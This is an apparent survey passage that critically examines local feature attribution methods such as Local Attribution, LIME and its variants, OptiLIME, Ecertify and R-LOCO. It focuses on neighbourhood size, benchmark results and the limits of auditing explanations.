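Nor does the box guarantee an unchanged decision. Suppose a model chooses class A over class B while A's score is higher, and A leads by 0.5 at x = [6, 8, 6, 10]. Let the lead change at the rates (−2, 1, 0, −0.5) as the four features increase. If each feature moves by half its permitted range in the direction that hurts A, the lead falls by

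0.15 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625,

and the model now chooses B. For this model, the whole box would preserve the decision only if s were above 50. A different input, or a different model, would need a different value.

The box is a definition, though Zhu and colleagues present it as a theorem, and they say they assume that importance assessed inside it is valid. The algorithm never checks the predicted class at a sampled input. Such a check would be easy to add, since *MFABA* already uses one to decide when to stop. The experiments don't measure how many sampled inputs keep the original class either, so how often the decision holds inside the box is unknown.

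The claim that important features do not change inside the box also needs qualifying, because with s = 20 each can change by up to 5%, and all can change at once.

### How Local Attribution samples the box

LA defines a feature's importance by its share of the expected change in the loss within the local space. The obvious way to estimate this would be to draw points z at random from a half-sized box, with half-widths εᵢ/2, and average the change in the loss. For small changes,

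L(z; y) − L(x; y) ≈ Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂L(x; y)/∂xᵢ.

The approximate change in the loss averages to zero over the box because the box is symmetric around x. Each z has a mirror image on the other side of x, where the approximate change has the same size and the opposite sign. For example, if raising the first feature by 0.15 adds 0.3 to the loss, lowering it by 0.15 subtracts 0.3. Including curvature would make the average nonzero, but Zhu and colleagues consider second derivatives too computationally demanding here.

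They instead add an exploration step, which moves each z in the direction that raises the loss:

u(z) = z + (ε/2) · sign(∇L(z; y)).

Feature i then gets the attribution

LAᵢ(x) = E[(uᵢ(z) − zᵢ) · ∂L(z; y)/∂zᵢ].

The step cannot leave the local space. The point z lies within εᵢ/2 of xᵢ in each feature and the step adds at most another εᵢ/2, so u(z) lies within εᵢ of xᵢ. In the example, the first feature starts between 5.85 and 6.15, moves by 0.15, and ends between 5.7 and 6.3.

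A number times its own sign is its absolute value, so each untargeted step adds

(εᵢ/2) · |∂L(z; y)/∂zᵢ|

to the attribution of feature i. With the half-widths [0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5] and the gradient (2, −1, 0, 0.5), a step adds (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.125).

The attribution does not show the direction of each effect. Raising the first feature increases the loss and raising the second reduces it, but both receive positive numbers. The attribution also closely resembles an older one, Gradient × Input. Since εᵢ is xᵢ/s, the quantity above equals xᵢ|∂L/∂zᵢ|/(2s), and at z = x this is the absolute value of Gradient × Input for the loss, multiplied by a constant. LA also takes the gradient at several points near x.

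The loss of direction matters for the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concern methods that are complete and linear. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ABE*, a software framework with 17 attribution methods, argue that attack-based attribution performs better than random guessing because it isn't linear. But the fact that a theorem doesn't apply to a method doesn't show that the method works. For the three one-feature models used earlier, with slopes of 0, ½ and −1 at x = 2, an untargeted step based on the output and s = 20 gives 0, 0.025 and 0.05. These values correctly show how strongly each model responds nearby, but not whether an applicant should raise or lower x.

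LA also runs targeted attacks, choosing the other classes in descending order of the model's confidence. It does this because of how the loss combines the outputs for different classes. Let zⱼ now be the network's raw score for class j, before softmax converts the scores into probabilities pⱼ. The derivative of L(x; y) with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ − 1 for class y and pⱼ for any other class.

Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, and so predicts the first. An untargeted attack weights the gradients of the three scores by −0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, so the least likely class contributes little. An attack that targets the least likely class uses the weights 0.9, 0.06 and −0.96. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect the targeted phase to recover information about other classes that the untargeted phase misses.

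The published formulas can reverse the ranking of features when they combine the two phases. A targeted step goes against the gradient of the target's loss, so the product of step and gradient is negative, and the pseudocode subtracts this contribution. With two classes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both gradients are multiples of D, the gradient of the difference between the two scores. At x, the untargeted phase adds 0.1 × (εᵢ/2)|Dᵢ| and the targeted phase subtracts 0.9 × (εᵢ/2)|Dᵢ|, which leaves −0.8 × (εᵢ/2)|Dᵢ|. The most influential feature therefore gets the lowest number. A reversed ranking would be unlikely to produce the good scores that Zhu and colleagues report, so their experiments presumably add the two contributions or rank features by absolute size. The pseudocode also has a plus sign in the targeted step where the formula has a minus.

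**Which points the algorithm visits.** The derivation draws z at random, but the algorithm uses no random draws. It starts at x and repeats

x^k = x + (ε/2) · sign(∇L(x^(k−1); y)).

Each step of LA restarts from x and uses only the signs of the previous gradient. This avoids the drift of an ordinary attack, whose steps accumulate. Zhu and colleagues show an example in which an ordinary attack changes the original decision within two steps.

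Restarting from x limits which inputs are sampled. After x itself, each one is a corner of the half-sized box, except that any feature with a derivative of zero keeps its value from x. In the example, the first step leads to (6.15, 7.8, 6, 10.25). If the gradient there has the same signs as at x, every later step leads to the same point, so twenty iterations use only two distinct inputs. Zhu and colleagues treat an unchanged sign as evidence that a feature needs no further exploration and a changed sign as a mark of sensitivity. That saves effort when the loss is nearly linear, but the loss could bend elsewhere in the box without affecting the signs at this corner.

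The corners also break the symmetry that the derivation needs, because they all raise the loss and have no mirror images to cancel them. If the loss is linear with gradient (2, −1, 0, 0.5), moving from x to the corner raises it by 0.625, and the exploration step raises it by another 0.625. LA attributes only the second increase to the features, which is half of the total change.

Zhu and colleagues base their proof of the sensitivity axiom on an equality between the attributions and the expected change in the loss. But Sundararajan and colleagues stated the axiom as a comparison between an input and a baseline. In the small model min(1, x₁) + 0.1x₂, LA with s = 20 would give x₁ nothing at (2, 1), because x₁ does not affect the output anywhere in the local space, even though lowering it to 0 does. This is acceptable for a strictly local attribution, but it means that LA satisfies only a local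 version of the axiom. *ABE* similarly classes the method as complete locally but not globally.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues tested LA on 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with four image classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, VGG16 and MaxViT-T. They compared it with eleven other methods, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and the three attack-based methods. They set s to 20 and used 20 iterations, or 30 for MaxViT-T.

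The comparison uses two scores. For the insertion score, one starts from a blank image, usually all black or all white, restores the original pixels from most to least important, and records the model's probability for the predicted class at each stage. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Higher is better because a good ranking restores the probability quickly. For the deletion score, one starts from the original image and blanks out the most important pixels first, so a lower score is better.

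For example, suppose an image has four pixels and the model gives the class a probability of 0 when all four are blank. If restoring the pixels one by one in the order of one ranking gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.69. If another ranking gives 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.21.

Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, and the earlier evaluation code ranked each colour separately. Zhu and colleagues consider this a bias because an attribution method treats every value as a separate feature, so they rank all the values together. They also repeated the tests with separate rankings.

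| Network | Insertion, one ranking: LA | Insertion, one ranking: best rival | Insertion, separate rankings: LA | Insertion, separate rankings: best rival | Deletion, one ranking: LA | Deletion, one ranking: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.544 | 0.443 (AttEXplore) | 0.646 | 0.619 (AttEXplore) | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.520 | 0.415 (AGI) | 0.550 | 0.504 (AttEXplore) | 0.049 | 0.023 |
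| VGG16 | 0.421 | 0.329 (AGI) | 0.437 | 0.443 (AttEXplore) | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.671 | 0.521 (AGI) | 0.705 | 0.645 (AGI) | 0.233 | 0.163 |

With one ranking, LA has the best insertion score on all four networks by a clear margin. Separate rankings cut its lead to between 0.03 and 0.06 on three networks and put it slightly behind AttEXplore on VGG16. On a further set of 1,000 images with separate rankings, LA stays ahead on VGG16, at 0.320 against 0.309. In the single-ranking results for those images, the MaxViT-T figures repeat the VGG16 figures for every method, which is a copying error.

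The abstract reports an average improvement of 38.21% over state-of-the-art methods. That number matches LA's average relative gain in insertion over only two methods, AGI and AttEXplore, when all values are ranked together. The same calculation with separate rankings gives about 9%. Ranking all values together is well justified, but most of the reported gain depends on that choice.

On deletion, however, SmoothGrad beats LA on every network, with about half its score or less on the first three, and so does Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that adapts the path to the model. Zhu and colleagues give insertion more weight because they argue that a ranking means little once the important features have gone, so only the start of the deletion curve is informative. But the insertion curve starts from a blank image, which also lacks every important feature. By their own definition, most images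 near the start of that curve are out-of-distribution, because the model doesn't yet recognise the original class.

*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* gives another reason to trust insertion more than deletion, which is that the adversarial weaknesses of neural networks can distort deletion scores. But *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) treats both tests as special cases of an adversarial attack. This weakens the case for singling out deletion and leaves open whether either test is valid.

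Later comparisons are less favourable to LA. The image scores in *ABE* match those from separate rankings and add a fifth network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The method introduced in *Iterative Search Attribution for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu et al., 2024) has a higher insertion score than LA on all five networks. Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a network's internal layers, has a higher insertion score than LA on three, though its deletion scores are much worse. Zhu and colleagues had left Grad-CAM out because it doesn't give a separate value for each input dimension.

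*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* proposes AttEXplore++, a method that deliberately crosses the decision boundary. The paper doesn't test LA, but several of its scores for older methods match those for the further set of images to four decimal places, which suggests that both tests used the same images and procedure. AttEXplore++ has the higher insertion score on Inception-v3 (0.534 against 0.496) and VGG16 (0.349 against 0.320), while LA scores higher on ResNet-50 (0.447 against 0.438) and MaxViT-T (0.676 against 0.637). These results give no clear sign that staying inside the boundary is what makes an attribution good.

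LA does badly on text. *ABE* tested two networks on film and business reviews, and LA's deletion scores range from 0.69 to 0.82, against 0.10 to 0.12 for Integrated Gradients. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the networks, normally contain negative values, for which the widths of the local space aren't meaningful. That can't be the whole explanation, because SmoothGrad doesn't use those widths and scores about as badly.

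LA is also slow. *ABE* measured it at 0.01 to 0.04 images per second, compared with 2 to 12 for Integrated Gradients. The targeted phase takes most of the time. With 20 target classes and 20 iterations, LA needs 21 × 20 = 420 gradient evaluations per image, 400 of them for the targeted attacks.

### What the ablations isolate

In an ablation, which tests how much each part of a method contributes, Zhu and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks. Untargeted attacks gave higher insertion scores, while deletion scores differed little. The targeted phase therefore does worse on insertion, although it takes up most of the computation. More iterations raised the insertion score on Inception-v3 until it levelled off.

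Proportional widths beat constant widths on both scores and on every network. This supports the rule εᵢ = xᵢ/s, but part of the gain may come from how the test works. If the blank image is black, restoring a dark pixel hardly changes the picture, and proportional widths automatically push dark pixels towards the end of the ranking. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger values are less sensitive to change.

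Zhu and colleagues also varied s on Inception-v3. The insertion score peaked at s = 10, where each feature can move by up to 10%. The deletion score got worse as s increased, quickly at first and then more slowly. Both results favour a larger box than the one in the main experiments, which use s = 20 without explaining why. The pseudocode also uses s for the number of target classes, which makes the peak harder to interpret. If the experiments did the same, raising s from 10 to 20 halved the widths and doubled the number of targeted attacks, and the ablation cannot separate the two effects.

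## How large the neighbourhood should be

A simple model can usually match a complex one closely over a small neighbourhood, but the match covers few inputs besides x. As the neighbourhood grows, the simple model's single set of coefficients has to average over different kinds of behaviour in the complex model.

For the model x³ at x = 1, a straight-line fit worsens as the neighbourhood grows. Each row of the table uses a least-squares line fitted to the model's outputs at points spread evenly between 1 − h and 1 + h. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the line and the model. R² is the share of the variation in the model's output that the line reproduces, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than a constant.

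| Half-width h | Slope of the line | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 0.009 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 3.15 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

A box ten times as wide has about a hundred times the error, because a linear fit leaves out curvature, whose effect grows with the square of the distance. This favours small boxes, but a small box can miss a feature's effect. For min(1, x₁) + 0.1x₂, a box where x₁ is always above 1 gives a perfect fit but hides the effect that x₁ has below 1.

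### LIME's kernel width

The kernel width σ sets the size of LIME's neighbourhood. For tabular data, LIME's software puts all features on a common scale and sets σ to 0.75√d by default, where d is the number of features. The factor √d keeps a typical sample's weight from shrinking as d grows. LIME draws tabular samples from a normal distribution fitted to the training data rather than one centred on x, and on the common scale a typical sample lies about √d from an average input. At the default width, that sample's weight is exp(−d/(0.5625d)) = 0.17 for any d. With a fixed width of 0.75 and 13 features, it would be about 10⁻¹⁰.

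The factor 0.75 has no such rationale, and *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) points out that LIME adopts it without explanation. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) know of no effective way to find the best width. Users try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, which risks favouring explanations they already expected.

The neighbourhood's width, σ, can completely change the attribution. Gaudel and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to classify wines. For one wine, raising σ from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 set every coefficient to zero. In the two cases they plot, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the model's output, whatever the width.

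### Why a small width can erase the explanation

When the kernel width σ is very small, LIME can return a surrogate with all coefficients at zero, even though a smaller region should be easier to fit. This happens because LIME draws its samples before it applies the kernel. Shrinking σ reduces the weights of the samples away from x without moving them closer, until x itself holds nearly all of the total weight. A constant then fits the weighted data almost perfectly.

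LIME also uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With one feature, the fitted coefficient is

b = β · A/(A + λ),

where β is the coefficient without the penalty and A is the weighted sum of the samples' squared distances from their weighted mean. If A is 1,000 and λ is 1, the penalty hardly matters. If the weights are so small that A is 10⁻⁷, the coefficient shrinks to a ten-millionth of β.

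Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, calculate how small the weights become for images. LIME greys out each patch with probability one half. In their version of the kernel, the squared distance is the number of greyed patches, and the default σ is 0.25. For an image with 20 patches:

- A sample with ten patches greyed out has a weight of e⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰.
- A sample with one patch greyed out has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷.
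- Only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible masks grey out one patch or none, so 2,048 random samples have about a 4% chance of including even one of them.

These numbers depend on how one measures distance, so a kernel width means little without the distance that goes with it.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, recommend dropping the ridge penalty, because it is useful for noisy data and the model's outputs contain no noise. On a one-feature example, LIME's default penalty of 1 visibly distorted the slope, especially at small widths. However, Tan and colleagues found that removing the penalty made LIME's image explanations only slightly more stable. When almost all weights are close to zero, there is too little information to determine one solution, with or without a penalty.

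### Why most samples lie far away

Even when the weights are reasonable, LIME's image samples are far from the image, at corners of the box between x and the baseline. If the baseline is black, replacing a random half of the patches with it removes about half of the image's squared length ‖x‖², so the sample lies about √½ ‖x‖ ≈ 0.7‖x‖ from the image. Tan and colleagues measured this distance on ImageNet and also found 0.7‖x‖.

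A typical sample is therefore 70% as far from x as the black image, which lies at a distance of ‖x‖. Even the closest possible sample has one patch missing entirely, and no kernel width can produce a patch that is only slightly dimmed.

All the samples also lie on the baseline's side of x. If the baseline is black, LIME measures the effect of darkening patches but never of brightening them.

### Sampling closer instead of weighting

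The method of Gaudel and colleagues, s-LIME, sets the size when it draws the samples:

1. Choose σ. For images, σ is between 0 and 1.
2. For each patch, draw a number evenly between 1 − σ and 1, and blend the patch with black in that proportion. With σ = 0.1, no patch loses more than 10% of its brightness. For tabular data, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x.
3. Run the model on each sample and fit a linear surrogate, giving every sample the same weight.

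If the model is differentiable and the surrogate may use all features, the coefficients approach the gradient with respect to the patches or columns as σ shrinks, rather than going to zero. The method doesn't work on text, because there is no input halfway between a word and its absence.

Some models are simple enough that we can see which features they use. The table shows the share of those features that each method found on two tabular datasets, using the width with the highest average R².

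| Dataset | Model | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Compas | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Diabetes | Decision tree | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Compas | Decision tree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The gain is large for the smooth models but negligible for the trees. A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so s-LIME also returns zeros when σ is small enough. The same applies to the random forest in the wine example. For such models, sampling closer to the input removes the numerical failure, but the attributions at small scales are still zero. Gaudel and colleagues advise using a larger width or a rule-based explanation instead.

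s-LIME has a higher R² than LIME for most neural networks, for instance 0.87 against 0.44 for a ResNet on one set of time series. These scores are weaker evidence, because the two methods sample different neighbourhoods and a smaller one is easier to fit. The paper's claim that s-LIME is always more faithful, except on piecewise constant models, also does not hold for VGG16 on handwritten digits, where LIME scores 0.57 and s-LIME 0.56.

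The best σ can differ greatly between inputs to the same model. For three time series classified by that ResNet, R² peaked at σ = 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so any single default would be wrong by a factor of at least ten for at least one of them. For logistic regression, the same width was best for every input.

Tan and colleagues offer two alternatives to LIME's sampling. GLIME-Binomial builds LIME's weights into the sampling by keeping each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weighting all samples equally. Its explanation and LIME's converge as the number of samples grows. GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to x, so it needs no baseline and samples on all sides of the input.

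A comparison of LIME with two versions of GLIME used 100 ImageNet images, a ResNet-18 network and ten random seeds per image. It measured the overlap between seeds in the 20 highest-ranked patches, where 1 means identical sets. At a width of σ = 0.25, LIME's overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Both versions of GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples. LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and GLIME's was consistently higher.

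For GLIME-Binomial, stability at the smallest width may mean little. With σ = 0.25, the method keeps each patch with a probability of 0.9999999. In 400 samples of an image with 20 patches, the chance that it drops even one patch is below one in a thousand. If every sample is the original image, every seed gives the same explanation, but that explanation can't distinguish one patch from another. At σ = 0.5, the method drops about one patch in 55, which is enough to learn something. GLIME-Gauss avoids this problem because every sample differs from x.

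Tan and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough for an accurate explanation. Ignoring constants, the bound is d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ)/ε² for LIME and d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ)/ε² for GLIME-Binomial, where ε is the allowed error and δ the chance of exceeding it. These numbers of samples are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so the theorems don't quite establish the paper's conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples. Even in GLIME-Binomial's bound, the factor e^(4/σ²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ at σ = 0.25. The experiments are better evidence of the difference.

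### Choosing the largest width that still fits

OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues, keeps LIME's sampling and automates the choice of width. It relies on two opposing trends. As the neighbourhood widens, it includes more curvature, so R² falls. But repeated runs agree better, because a regression slope can be estimated more precisely when the points are spread out. Visani and colleagues confirmed both trends on a toy model with one feature, after removing the ridge penalty.

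The user sets a target for R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the largest width that meets it. If a width's R² is at or below the target, its score is that R². Above the target, the score is twice the target minus R², so an R² of 0.95 scores 0.85. The score peaks where R² equals the target. Because R² varies from run to run, OptiLIME uses Bayesian optimisation, which models the noisy results so far to choose the next width to try.

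They applied it to a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years from 79 clinical measurements. With a target of 0.9, an extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a smaller width and was less stable, which they attributed to the model being more curved there. The two searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop.

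OptiLIME makes the compromise visible, but the user still has to choose the target R². The search also assumes that R² falls steadily as the width grows. Gaudel and colleagues, using ordinary LIME on the wine data, observed R² both rising and falling with width. In that case several widths could meet the target, and the search might return any of them.

BayLIME makes the explanation less sensitive to the width by adding prior knowledge, such as an explanation from another method. In a simplified case with one feature, Zhao and colleagues show that its coefficient is

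b = β · A/(A + λ) + μ₀ · λ/(A + λ),

where μ₀ is the prior estimate and λ is now the confidence in it. LIME's ridge regression is the special case μ₀ = 0. When the kernel is so narrow that A approaches zero, LIME returns zero and BayLIME returns the prior. The result is steadier, but at small widths it comes from the prior rather than from the model's behaviour near x.

### Effective sample size and varying locality

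*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) extends LIME to models that combine images, text and tables. It sets σ to the median distance of the samples from x, so a sample at the median distance always has a weight of e⁻¹ = 0.37. This prevents the weights from collapsing, but the sampling procedure then determines how local the explanation is. If most masks remove half of the input, for example, σ is the distance from x to a half-masked input.

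An optional step, which adjusts how much each type of data counts towards the distance, includes a check on the effective sample size:

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of sample i. A thousand samples with equal weights have an N_eff of 1,000. If one of them has a weight of 1 and the rest have 10⁻⁷, N_eff is 1.0002, so the surrogate is in effect fitting a single point. The step penalises settings that fall below a minimum, though Qin and colleagues give no value for that minimum and don't test the check by itself. Anyone who runs LIME could calculate N_eff from the weights at no extra cost, and it would expose the failure in the wine example immediately.

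Repeated runs can disagree even when N_eff is sufficient. With 800 samples, LEMON's rankings had an average correlation between runs of 0.68 for one vision-language model and 0.60 for another.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study linear explanations of models with yes-or-no features and ask what a good fit guarantees at each level of locality. In their neighbourhood, an input z has probability proportional to e^(−σm), where m is the number of features on which z and x differ. A larger σ means a more local neighbourhood, the reverse of LIME's convention. Each feature changes independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). With 20 features, an average of 10 change when σ = 0, 5.4 when σ = 1 and 0.9 when σ = 3. The distribution is the same as GLIME-Binomial's, with σ in place of 1/σ².

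They require the explanation to use at most k features and to match the model exactly at x. Its fidelity error is the average squared difference between surrogate and model, divided by four. Its relevance error compares f(z) with f(x) in the same way, but only over inputs z that get the same surrogate output as x. A low relevance error means that inputs the explanation treats as equivalent to x really do get similar outputs. The two errors satisfy

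relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

Wherever the surrogate gives z the same output as x, that output is f(x), so the two errors agree. This is true of every z that shares the k chosen features with x, which happens with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. The fidelity error is therefore at least that fraction of the relevance error.

For k = 5, the factor is 32 when σ = 0, 4.8 when σ = 1 and 1.3 when σ = 3. So a good fit is a better guarantee in a tighter neighbourhood, but the guarantee covers less variation. When σ is large, nearly every sampled input is x itself, so both errors are close to zero for any explanation that matches the model at x.

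Locality can also affect how many samples are needed to compute these explanations. For the exact algorithm, the number of samples that guarantees a good result doesn't depend on σ, but it is high, at about 2.9 million for 100 features, k = 5, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. For a faster approximate algorithm, the number grows with cosh⁴(σ/2), so it is 19 times larger at σ = 3 than at σ = 1. In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, both algorithms had lower relevance errors than LIME at every level of locality tested, with far fewer samples than the theory requires. However, their method is designed to reduce relevance error, and LIME doesn't have to match the model at x.

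### When no ball is the right size

All these methods assume that some size gives both a good fit and a useful region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case where no size does. A third of the data lies on each of three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii slightly below 1, exactly 1 and slightly above 1. The classifier returns +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one.

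A proof shows that when a point on the outer sphere is explained with a ball and a linear classifier, either the explanation is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball (local loss of at least 1/6), or the ball contains almost no data (local mass of at most 3^(1−d)).

A large ball includes parts of all three spheres. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so it can't separate the middle layer from the layers on both sides of it, and the layers are also curved. A ball small enough to avoid the middle sphere contains only points labelled +1, so a constant classifier is perfect there. But such a ball covers only a small cap of the outer sphere, and the cap's share of the sphere shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises.

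| Dimension d | Largest local mass if the local loss is below 1/6 | Records needed to expect one in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3⁻⁹ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 19,683 |
| 100 | 3⁻⁹⁹ ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ |

A company with a million customers could still find about 50 of them in the ball if the data had ten features, but with a hundred features it would find only the customer being explained.

The construction is deliberately difficult. The gaps between the spheres depend on d, and the data spread in every direction, whereas real data with a hundred columns often vary in far fewer directions. The theorem also covers only balls and linear classifiers, and a surrogate that used the distance from the centre as a feature would solve the problem. The result shows that a good size need not exist, even for a classifier that is easy to describe, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.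 For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue, plausibly but without measuring it, that SmoothGrad's maps are so specific to one picture that the linear classifier they imply would hardly work on any other.

### How many records it takes to check an explanation

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also work out how a small local mass limits an outside auditor who can't query the model. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss exceeds a tolerance γ.

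Their auditing procedure splits the records into two groups. It takes the explanations of the first group and tests each one on the records from the second group that fall inside its region. If λ is the smallest local mass, the number of records this needs is at most about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the relative error allowed in γ, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share. In the ten-dimensional example, with γ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.1, the second term is about 50 million.

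No auditing procedure can avoid the dependence on λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct classifiers for which an auditor learns nothing about the quality of a region's explanation from a handful of records in that region, so combining evidence from many regions with one or two records each doesn't help. They prove that with fewer than roughly 1/(ελ) records, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances, every auditing procedure fails at least a third of the time on some classifier and set of explanations. The exact power of λ is slightly below 1 and approaches 1 as the tolerances shrink.

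Small neighbourhoods therefore have a drawback that R² doesn't measure. An explanation may fit perfectly within its region and still be impossible for an outsider to verify. Someone who can query the model can check it more easily, by creating test inputs inside the region instead of waiting for real records to fall there.

### The largest box on which an explanation holds

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) use such queries to find the neighbourhood's size after computing the explanation. They take an explanation from any method and look for the largest box centred on x in which the explanation's fidelity never falls below a threshold θ. Fidelity at a point is 1 minus the absolute difference between the surrogate's output and the model's.

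For the model min(1, x₁) + 0.1x₂ at (2, 1), the surrogate 1 + 0.1x₂ is exact wherever x₁ is at least 1. With θ = 0.75, errors of up to 0.25 are acceptable, so x₁ may fall to 0.75 and the largest box has a half-width of 1.25. Raising θ to 0.95 lowers the acceptable error to 0.05 and the half-width to 1.05. The half-width shows how far from the input the explanation applies, which a list of attributions alone does not show.

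The algorithm, Ecertify, tests a box by querying the model at up to Q points inside it. If every point meets the threshold, it tries a larger box, and if any point fails, it tries a smaller one. After a set number of boxes, ten in the experiments, it returns the largest that passed. It can choose the points in three ways:

- The uniform strategy draws them evenly from the part of the box not yet tested.
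- The incremental strategy draws random centres and samples around each one, using more centres and fewer points per centre at each round.
- The adaptive strategy repeatedly drops the half of the centres with the better fidelity and concentrates on the rest, where a violation is more likely.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the whole box is safe. Let p be the share of the tested region where fidelity is within ε of its lowest value. The chance that Q uniform samples all miss this part is (1 − p)^Q, which is at most e^(−pQ). With Q = 1,000 and p = 0.01, that chance is less than 1 in 20,000, but with p = 0.00001 it is 99%. Nobody knows p in advance, and Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the samples, which contain little information about the places the search has missed.

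Ecertify was tested on an artificial model for which the true half-width of the box is 1/d in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, where the true value is 0.1, the adaptive strategy returned 0.142 with 10 queries per box and 0.1 with 10,000. The incremental strategy still returned 0.117 with 10,000 queries, so it certified a box that was too large. In 1,000 dimensions with 10,000 queries, all three strategies came within about 10% of the true value in 0.6 to 14 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser adapted to the task took 289 seconds.

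If we know how fast the model's output can change, the part of the box near x needs no queries. Suppose the output changes by at most l per unit of distance, the surrogate matches the model at x, and the surrogate's coefficient vector has length ‖w‖. The surrogate's error then stays below 1 − θ within a distance of (1 − θ)/(‖w‖ + l) from x. If θ = 0.75 and both l and ‖w‖ are 1, that distance is 0.125.

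If a box has a guarantee, its explanation can also be reused for other records inside the box. On a credit dataset with 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues needed only about one LIME explanation for every ten records they were explaining, and less than 20% of the queries that separate explanations would have needed. This works only if the boxes contain other records, so it is much less promising for images.

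The user still has to choose θ, and the worst point in the box determines the box's size. If that point is an input that would never occur in practice, the box is smaller than it needs to be.

### Regions that follow the model's behaviour

A box centred on x has to stop at the nearest place where the explanation fails, even if the explanation holds much further away in other directions. Dividing the input space according to the model's behaviour avoids this. GLEAMS (2024) splits the space into cells and fits a linear model in each. For min(1, x₁) + 0.1x₂, an ideal split at x₁ = 1 gives two cells with coefficients (1, 0.1) and (0, 0.1), and both fits are exact. The cell that contains (2, 1) extends without limit in every direction except towards the bend.

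Amoukou and Brunel reach a similar design because they object to LIME and local Shapley values. They hold that an attribution method should give no importance to a feature that doesn't influence the output, unless the feature is statistically dependent on one that does. Both methods break this rule in Amoukou and Brunel's model with a switch at x₆ = 0. A narrower kernel would reduce LIME's error, but inputs close to the switch would still have samples on both sides of it.

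Their method, R-LOCO, first divides the input space into regions where the same features matter to a similar degree. Within each region, it applies a global importance method, which measures how much a feature matters across many inputs. The name refers to leaving out covariates, which means removing a feature and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Each input then receives the attribution computed for its region. In the example, the region with negative x₆ uses only x₁ and x₂, so leaving out x₃ there doesn't make the predictions worse, and x₃ receives no attribution.

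Regions also share data between inputs. Every record in a region contributes to the same estimate, so the attribution doesn't depend on a few random samples around x. A region can also have much more local mass than a small ball.

Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a region's boundary can receive quite different attributions. An attribution computed within a region can also miss the feature that defines the region. If x₆ only selects the formula, leaving it out makes no difference among inputs where it is always negative, so it gets no credit, even though changing its sign would replace the whole calculation. Similarly, x₁ gets no credit at (2, 1) in the cell above the bend. A reader who sees only the attribution would conclude that x₁ is irrelevant. Reporting the cell's boundary, x₁ ≥ 1, as well shows where that stops being true.

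## Keeping gradients and integration paths close to real data

A small neighbourhood can still contain almost no realistic inputs. Training shapes a model's outputs on real data, but elsewhere the outputs depend partly on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. A gradient combines rates of change in every direction, including directions in which real inputs don't vary.

Suppose two columns of a table always match because two departments recorded the same measurement. All the data then lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The models x₁, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ return identical outputs for every record, but their gradients are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (2, −1).

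Each gradient splits into a part along the data line and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the line is (½, ½) for all three models because they agree on how the output changes from one real record to the next. The perpendicular parts are (½, −½), (0, 0) and (1½, −1½). The data do not determine these parts, so an attribution that includes them partly reflects arbitrary model behaviour.

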